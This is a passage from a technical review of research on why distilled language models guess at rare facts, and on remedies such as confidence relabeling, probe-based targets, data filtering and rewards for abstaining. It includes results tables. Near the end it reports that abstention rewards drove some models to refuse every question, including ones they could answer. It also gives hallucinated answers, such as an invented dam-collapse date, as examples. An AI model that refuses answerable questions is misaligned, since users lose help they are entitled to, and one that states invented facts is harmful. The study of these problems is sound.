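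An experiment could separate these possibilities by training three copies of one instruction-trained student on equal numbers of traces from the same teacher. One copy would get only mathematics, another only factual questions the student can already answer, and the third only factual questions it can't. The researcher would then count abstentions on obscure facts and on problems with missing information. If mathematics reduced abstention on obscure facts as much as the factual questions the student can't answer did, the knowledge gap would not be needed to explain the drop. Part of this requires no new training, because Zhang, Bjerva and Biswas have released their factual traces and the models they trained on them.

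## Training methods that try to remove the fault

If a student guesses because its teacher knew more, it should guess less when training hides the teacher's certainty, leaves out the teacher's facts or rewards the student for abstaining. Researchers have tried all three. But a method can work even if the explanation behind it is wrong, because training a model directly on the desired behavior may correct a fault whatever its cause. The control conditions in these studies are therefore often more informative than the main results.

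### Replacing the teacher's confidence

Zhang and colleagues, whose three propositions predict that a better-informed teacher makes its student overconfident, also designed a remedy. With a worked solution or other extra context in view, their teacher states a confidence close to 1, and ordinary training pulls the student toward the same number. Their method keeps the teacher's corrections to the reasoning and changes the number:

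1. The student answers a question $x$ several times without help, and a program checks each answer.
2. The student's success rate is the share of its $K$ answers that are right, where $R$ is 1 for a right answer $a_k$ and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\hat\mu(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R(x, a_k)$$

3. The student writes one more response. The training program overwrites the confidence stated at its end with $\hat\mu(x)$, and does the same to the confidence in the teacher's extra context.
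4. Teacher and student both assign probabilities to the edited response, and training lowers the reverse KL between them at every token, as usual.

A student that gets a question right in two of eight attempts learns to write a confidence of "0.25" after its reasoning. Eight attempts were enough in the experiments. With fewer, the targets were too coarse and the student stayed overconfident.

If the student's overconfidence comes from copying the teacher's, this change should remove it and leave accuracy about the same. Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on science questions and on tool use, where a model has to call software correctly. The table compares the original models with versions trained by SDFT, an ordinary form of self-distillation, and by the revised form. The confidence gap is mean confidence minus accuracy.

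| Model and test | Training | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Confidence gap | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, science | None | 31.0% | 0.897 | +58.7 points | 0.587 |
| | Ordinary | 49.1% | 0.972 | +48.1 | 0.486 |
| | Revised | 50.0% | 0.382 | −11.8 | 0.266 |
| Qwen, tools | None | 64.7% | 0.971 | +32.4 | 0.324 |
| | Ordinary | 67.6% | 0.996 | +32.0 | 0.321 |
| | Revised | 70.6% | 0.699 | −0.7 | 0.228 |
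| Olmo, science | None | 33.8% | 0.831 | +49.3 | 0.492 |
| | Ordinary | 45.2% | 0.882 | +43.0 | 0.429 |
| | Revised | 44.8% | 0.529 | +8.1 | 0.176 |
| Olmo, tools | None | 54.4% | 0.911 | +36.7 | 0.367 |
| | Ordinary | 67.6% | 0.981 | +30.5 | 0.304 |
| | Revised | 72.1% | 0.891 | +17.0 | 0.177 |

The revised method greatly reduced overconfidence with almost no loss of accuracy. The average gap slightly overstates the improvement. On tool use, Qwen's gap nearly vanished but its calibration error was still 0.228, so the model must have been too confident about some answers and not confident enough about others.

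Zhang and colleagues' figures show ordinary self-distillation narrowing the gap between confidence and accuracy, although they write that it widens the gap. On science questions, Qwen's mean confidence rose from 0.897 to 0.972, but its accuracy rose by more, so the gap shrank from 58.7 to 48.1 points. Confidence rose and the gap shrank in all eight of their comparisons, which include a second method called SDPO. The results are therefore better evidence that overconfidence persists through distillation than that distillation makes it worse. They also measured how often a right answer gets a strictly higher confidence than a wrong one. For Qwen on tool use, this fell from 0.396 to 0.085 because nearly every answer now had a confidence near 1. In the other three cases, it rose twice and fell once.

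One of their baselines counts against their explanation. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that has no teacher, left the models about as badly calibrated as SDPO did. Calibration error was higher with GRPO in three of four comparisons, for example 0.353 against 0.286 for Olmo on science. So overconfidence of this size doesn't require a better-informed teacher, and the original models were already very overconfident. Training a model to state its measured success rate should help wherever the overconfidence came from.

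The method also does not change the rest of the response. A student trained this way on questions about dams might still invent the spring snowmelt and answer "17 May 1978", and then add "Confidence: 0.05". That warning would help the user, but none of these tests involved recalling rare facts, and the learned confidence transferred only partly between subjects. After training on tool use, Qwen's calibration error on chemistry questions was 0.358 with the revised method and 0.599 with the ordinary one.

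### Confidence targets from hidden states

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, did test rare facts. They put questions from TriviaQA, EntityQuestions, Natural Questions and a checked version of SimpleQA to two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B. Qwen got 6.6% of the SimpleQA questions right, and its stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.661. They then trained a linear probe, using only TriviaQA, to predict whether an answer will be right from the model's internal state just before it gives that answer. The probe's calibration error was 0.075 on SimpleQA. On EntityQuestions it was 0.014, compared with 0.529 for the stated confidence.

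This fills part of a hole in the earlier evidence. The probes that Shi and colleagues used after fine-tuning had learned from questions with false premises, whereas these are ordinary questions with true answers. Qwen3-14B is also itself a distilled model. It seems, then, that a distilled model can keep a readable internal sign of whether it knows a fact, even when its stated confidence doesn't reflect it. (Nobody measured the sign before distillation, so it may once have been stronger.)

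The probe is worst at separating right answers from wrong ones for the rarest facts. A low calibration error is weak evidence when nearly all answers are wrong, so a better test is whether right answers get higher scores than wrong ones. The probe ranked a right answer above a wrong one 91% of the time for Qwen on EntityQuestions, but only 63% of the time for Ministral on SimpleQA, where chance is 50%.

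Imitating a teacher does not train a student to use this internal sign, but other training can. Xi and colleagues sampled 20 reasoning traces per TriviaQA question from each model, replaced the confidence stated in each trace with a new number, and dropped traces whose wording clashed with it. They then fine-tuned the base version of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining traces. They compared three sources for the new number: the probe's score, the share of the model's answers to the question that were correct, and the share of its answers that agreed with the one in the trace. The table gives the calibration error of the resulting students, with an average over the three tests not used in training.

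| Source of the confidence | Qwen, TriviaQA | Qwen, other tests | Ministral, TriviaQA | Ministral, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no training | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.247 | 0.634 |
| Traces left unchanged | 0.159 | 0.522 | not given | not given |
| Share of right answers | 0.093 | 0.227 | 0.123 | 0.251 |
| Share of agreeing answers | 0.063 | 0.236 | 0.052 | 0.169 |
| Probe, each trace | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.029 | 0.140 |
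| Probe, averaged over the question | 0.012 | 0.099 | 0.031 | 0.089 |

Accuracy hardly depended on the source of the number. Qwen's accuracy on the other tests was about 28% in every case, slightly above the original model's 26%.

The row with unchanged traces matters most for the argument about better-informed teachers. In that row, the student learned from a model of the same family and size, with roughly the same stored facts, and inherited nearly all of that model's overconfidence. Copying an overconfident source is therefore enough to make a student overconfident, even without a gap in knowledge. However, the source model may have learned its own overconfidence from a larger teacher.

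Each student also learned the errors in its target. On 13.4% of questions, the share of agreeing answers was far below the probe's score and underestimated the model's accuracy by 0.38. The student trained on that share underestimated accuracy on those questions too.

It is more surprising that the share of right answers did poorly as a target, because it estimated the model's accuracy on the training questions better than the probe did. To find out why, Xi and colleagues made two hybrid targets for Qwen. Combining the probe's ranking of the traces with the values from the share of right answers gave an error of 0.145 on the unfamiliar tests, while the reverse combination gave 0.233. The benefit therefore came from the ranking, and 92% of it (measured by the squared error of the confidence) came from questions that the model got right less than 5% of the time. Their explanation is that the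 probe's ranking depends only on what the model's internal state encodes, so the student can learn it as a general rule. Accuracy also varies for reasons that the internal state doesn't encode, and the student can only memorize that part, one question at a time. As with dates, a confidence target can be correct and still be something the student has no way to work out.

Zhang and colleagues use the share of correct answers as their target, so their method might work less well on rare facts than on science questions. The two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

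Training a model on better confidence targets doesn't stop it from giving false answers. In one training example, the model names York instead of Glasgow as the first British city to be European City of Culture, with a confidence of 85. Relabeling only lowers that number to 66. In a test on multiple-choice questions, when a model gave the same wrong answer however the options were ordered, every source of confidence stayed between 0.65 and 0.89. A developer could have the model decline to answer when its confidence is below some threshold, but it would still state misconceptions like these.

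### Plans without facts

If students learn to guess by copying facts they haven't learned, another remedy is to remove facts from the training data. In *Distilling Reasoning Without Knowledge*, Kietkajornrit, Tarifi and Asgharbeygi (2026) trained a student to plan an answer and request the facts it needs, but never to supply them. When asked about the Teton Dam, such a student should write a search request for the date of the collapse and leave the date blank.

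The teacher, GPT-5.2, wrote plans for 1,596 questions under instructions not to answer them, and the researchers checked by hand that the plans contained no answers. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the plans. To answer a question, the student writes a plan, a program runs the searches on Google, and unmodified copies of Qwen3-8B extract the facts, do any calculations and write the answer. The copy that writes the answer has instructions to use only the retrieved facts and to state when they are insufficient.

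The test was SEAL-0, a set of 111 questions that strong models with web access had repeatedly failed to answer correctly. One example is how many basketball players have scored 60 or more points in a regular-season NBA game since 2023. The numbers of right answers are calculated from the published percentages.

| System, all based on Qwen3-8B | Right answers | Time per question |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, no search | 2 (1.8%) | 159.9 s |
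| Search, untrained planner with reasoning | 4 (3.6%) | 107.9 s |
| Search, untrained planner without reasoning | 7 (6.3%) | 41.1 s |
| Search, trained planner | 12 (10.8%) | 27.8 s |

The system with the trained planner was the best and fastest, but it beat the best untrained one by only five questions. The experiment also falls short as a test of the explanation. Kietkajornrit and colleagues did not count abstentions, so the 99 remaining responses could be false statements, admissions of ignorance or a mixture. They also didn't test a student that learned from traces with the facts left in and used the same search system, so we can't tell whether leaving out the facts affected guessing. SEAL-0 mostly tests whether a system can cope with changing facts and conflicting web pages, which is a different problem from recalling an obscure date.

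The drawback is dependence on lookup. The student looks up facts it may already have stored, search and extraction take up most of the time, and a wrong search result can go straight into the answer. The models that read the results could also fill gaps from memory despite their instructions.

### Removing what the student does not know

A more direct test removes the facts that the student has not stored from the training data. If the knowledge gap causes guessing, this should reduce false statements even without extra refusals in the data. In Becker and colleagues' experiment on biographies, refusals in the rewritten data may explain part of the improvement, but the team also tried other methods on the same prompts, which help separate the effect of refusals from that of removing unknown claims. The numbers of unsupported claims are calculated from the published figures.

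| Training responses | Biographies declined, of 500 | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, written by people | 4 | 5,061 | about 9,000 | 36.0% |
| Claims with low model confidence removed | 3 | 5,043 | about 6,100 | 45.1% |
| Claims the model can't recall removed | 252 | 2,561 | about 2,000 | 56.2% |
| The model's own text | 6 | 5,066 | about 9,800 | 34.0% |
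| The model's own text, checked against Wikipedia | 6 | 3,663 | about 5,000 | 42.3% |

The second row comes closest to a clean test of the knowledge-gap argument. Removing claims to which the base model gave a low probability did not teach the student to decline, but the student made about a third fewer unsupported claims and as many supported ones as before. The content of the training text therefore matters independently of any refusals in it, as the argument predicts. Many of the 500 people are obscure, so the result is relevant to rare facts, although the training responses came from crowd workers and contained no reasoning traces.

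Closing the gap between what the teacher and the student know is not enough to remove the fault. In the fourth row, the model trained on its own text, so the teacher could not know more than the student, but the student made at least as many unsupported claims as before. The model's text contains guesses, and training on them also rewards guessing. Checking the text and removing the false claims improved the results.

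Recall-based filtering was the most effective method, but it also caused the largest loss of supported claims, cutting their number in half. Nearly all the refusals were about subjects for which the ordinary student had made things up. On a second test with a broader range of subjects, the student also declined to describe some well-known ones. A better trade-off may be possible, since Alibaba's own chat version of the same small model declined 243 of the biographies and still made 6,100 supported claims, 60.5% of its total.

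*High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (2025) extends the idea to chains of reasoning. The pre-trained model writes a solution, and a larger model compares it with a reference solution to find the first mistake. The method replaces everything from that mistake on with the words "Unsure from here" and trains the model on the result. For biographies, it deletes false statements instead. One 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained this way on biographies, mathematics, medicine and programming got 87% of its statements and steps right, compared with 51% after ordinary fine-tuning. But it supplied only 25% of the correct material that complete answers would need, about half as much as the ordinary model. Cutting responses at random to the same average length gave a worse balance of correctness and completeness, so shortening alone does not explain the benefit.

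Neither of these studies filtered a larger model's traces. For BARREL, Yang and colleagues chose traces based on the knowledge of one of DeepSeek's student models, but they added refusals at the same time. *HALT* explicitly excludes distillation from a stronger model.

A developer could also adapt the teacher instead of filtering its traces. *Distillation Traps and Guards* used rewards to make teachers impossible to copy, but the same method can make them easier to learn from. Reversing the sign of one term gives the teacher a higher reward for correct responses that are also likely under a small model. This somewhat discourages the teacher from including a date that its student would be very unlikely to produce. Students of these teachers outperformed students trained with standard methods on mathematics, knowledge questions and following instructions. These task scores don't show whether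 the students guessed less.

### Rewarding abstention after distillation

The other approach retrains a student that already guesses. *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) applied reinforcement learning to DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter Qwen student. A right answer earned 2 points, a refusal 1 and a wrong answer −1. The student could also earn up to 1 point for facts in its trace that matched Wikipedia, and it gained or lost 1 point for its format. Ignoring the points for facts and format, answering has a higher expected score than refusing only if the chance of being right is above two-thirds.

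The researchers tested the student on 300 SimpleQA questions. The counts are calculated from their percentages.

| Further training of the student | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 234 | 61 |
| DeepSeek-R1's traces | 23 | 250 | 27 |
| KnowRL | 5 | 173 | 122 |
| KnowRL, with refusals costing 1 point | 3 | 236 | 61 |

The second row, which Ren and colleagues included only as a baseline, is among the most direct measurements of how trace distillation changes answers about rare facts. After they fine-tuned the student on R1's correct traces for factual questions from other datasets, it declined to answer fewer than half as many SimpleQA questions as before. When they repeated the test with five sampled responses per question, the share of refusals fell from 34.3% to 9.0% and the share of wrong answers rose from 62.5% to 82.5%.

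That is what the knowledge-gap argument predicts. But the student also got 23 questions right instead of 5, so the new answers were not all blind guesses. The experiment doesn't identify the cause, because nobody sorted the traces by what the student already knew. Every trace also ended in an answer, so the student could have learned from the endings alone to always give one.

Reinforcement learning doubled the refusals and removed about a quarter of the wrong answers. This gain depended on the reward for refusing and disappeared when refusals lost a point. Checking the facts in the trace added little, since 57.7% of answers were wrong with that part of the reward and 60.7% without it. It is uncertain whether the training weakened reasoning. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, accuracy fell from 40.9% to 36.9% when the model always chose its most probable token, but rose from 45.5%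 to 47.0% when averaged over five sampled runs.

The SimpleQA figures can't establish Ren and colleagues' conclusion that the student learned to recognize the limits of its knowledge. Before the training, the student answered 239 questions and got 5 right. Afterward it answered 178, or 61 fewer, and got less than 3% of them right. If it had declined 61 of the original 239 at random, it would have lost about one right answer on average. A student that had learned only to refuse more often would therefore get much the same results on this test as one that had learned when to refuse. The trained student's success rate was also far below the two-thirds needed to make answering better than declining.

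Needless refusals are easier to see when a model can answer more of the questions correctly. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* tested rewards for abstaining on multiple-choice medical questions, using small chat models. With a half-point penalty for abstaining, Granite-3.3-2B got 49.1% of the questions right and never abstained. With a reward of 0.3 points for abstaining, it abstained on every question and so got none right. The same reward worked better on Qwen3-4B, which abstained on 41.0% of the questions while its wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%. On open-ended questions, the rewards had little effect because the models rarely abstained during training, a problem Goldberg had foreseen.

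*KARL* (2026) describes how a model can slide into refusing too much. In the common form of this training, the model answers each question several times, and each response is scored by how far its reward lies above or below the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, with a share $f$ of abstentions. If an abstention earns $r_{\text{abs}}$ and a wrong answer earns a smaller reward $r_{\text{wrong}}$, the score of an abstention is

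$$\frac{(1-f)(r_{\text{abs}} - r_{\text{wrong}})}{\sqrt{f(1-f)}\,(r_{\text{abs}} - r_{\text{wrong}})} = \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}$$

If one of eight responses abstains and the other seven are wrong, the abstention gets a normalized score of 2.6, no matter how far the reward for abstaining exceeds the reward for a wrong answer. Such groups are common early in training. In the experiments in *KARL*, a fixed reward for abstaining made abstentions climb rapidly while accuracy declined. Rewarding only right answers raised accuracy but reduced abstentions to zero.

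When the student is asked about rare facts, most groups will contain no right answer, so this pressure is strongest where the student should abstain. The habit of abstaining could then spread to questions it can answer, just as a habit of guessing can spread from the questions in a teacher's traces.
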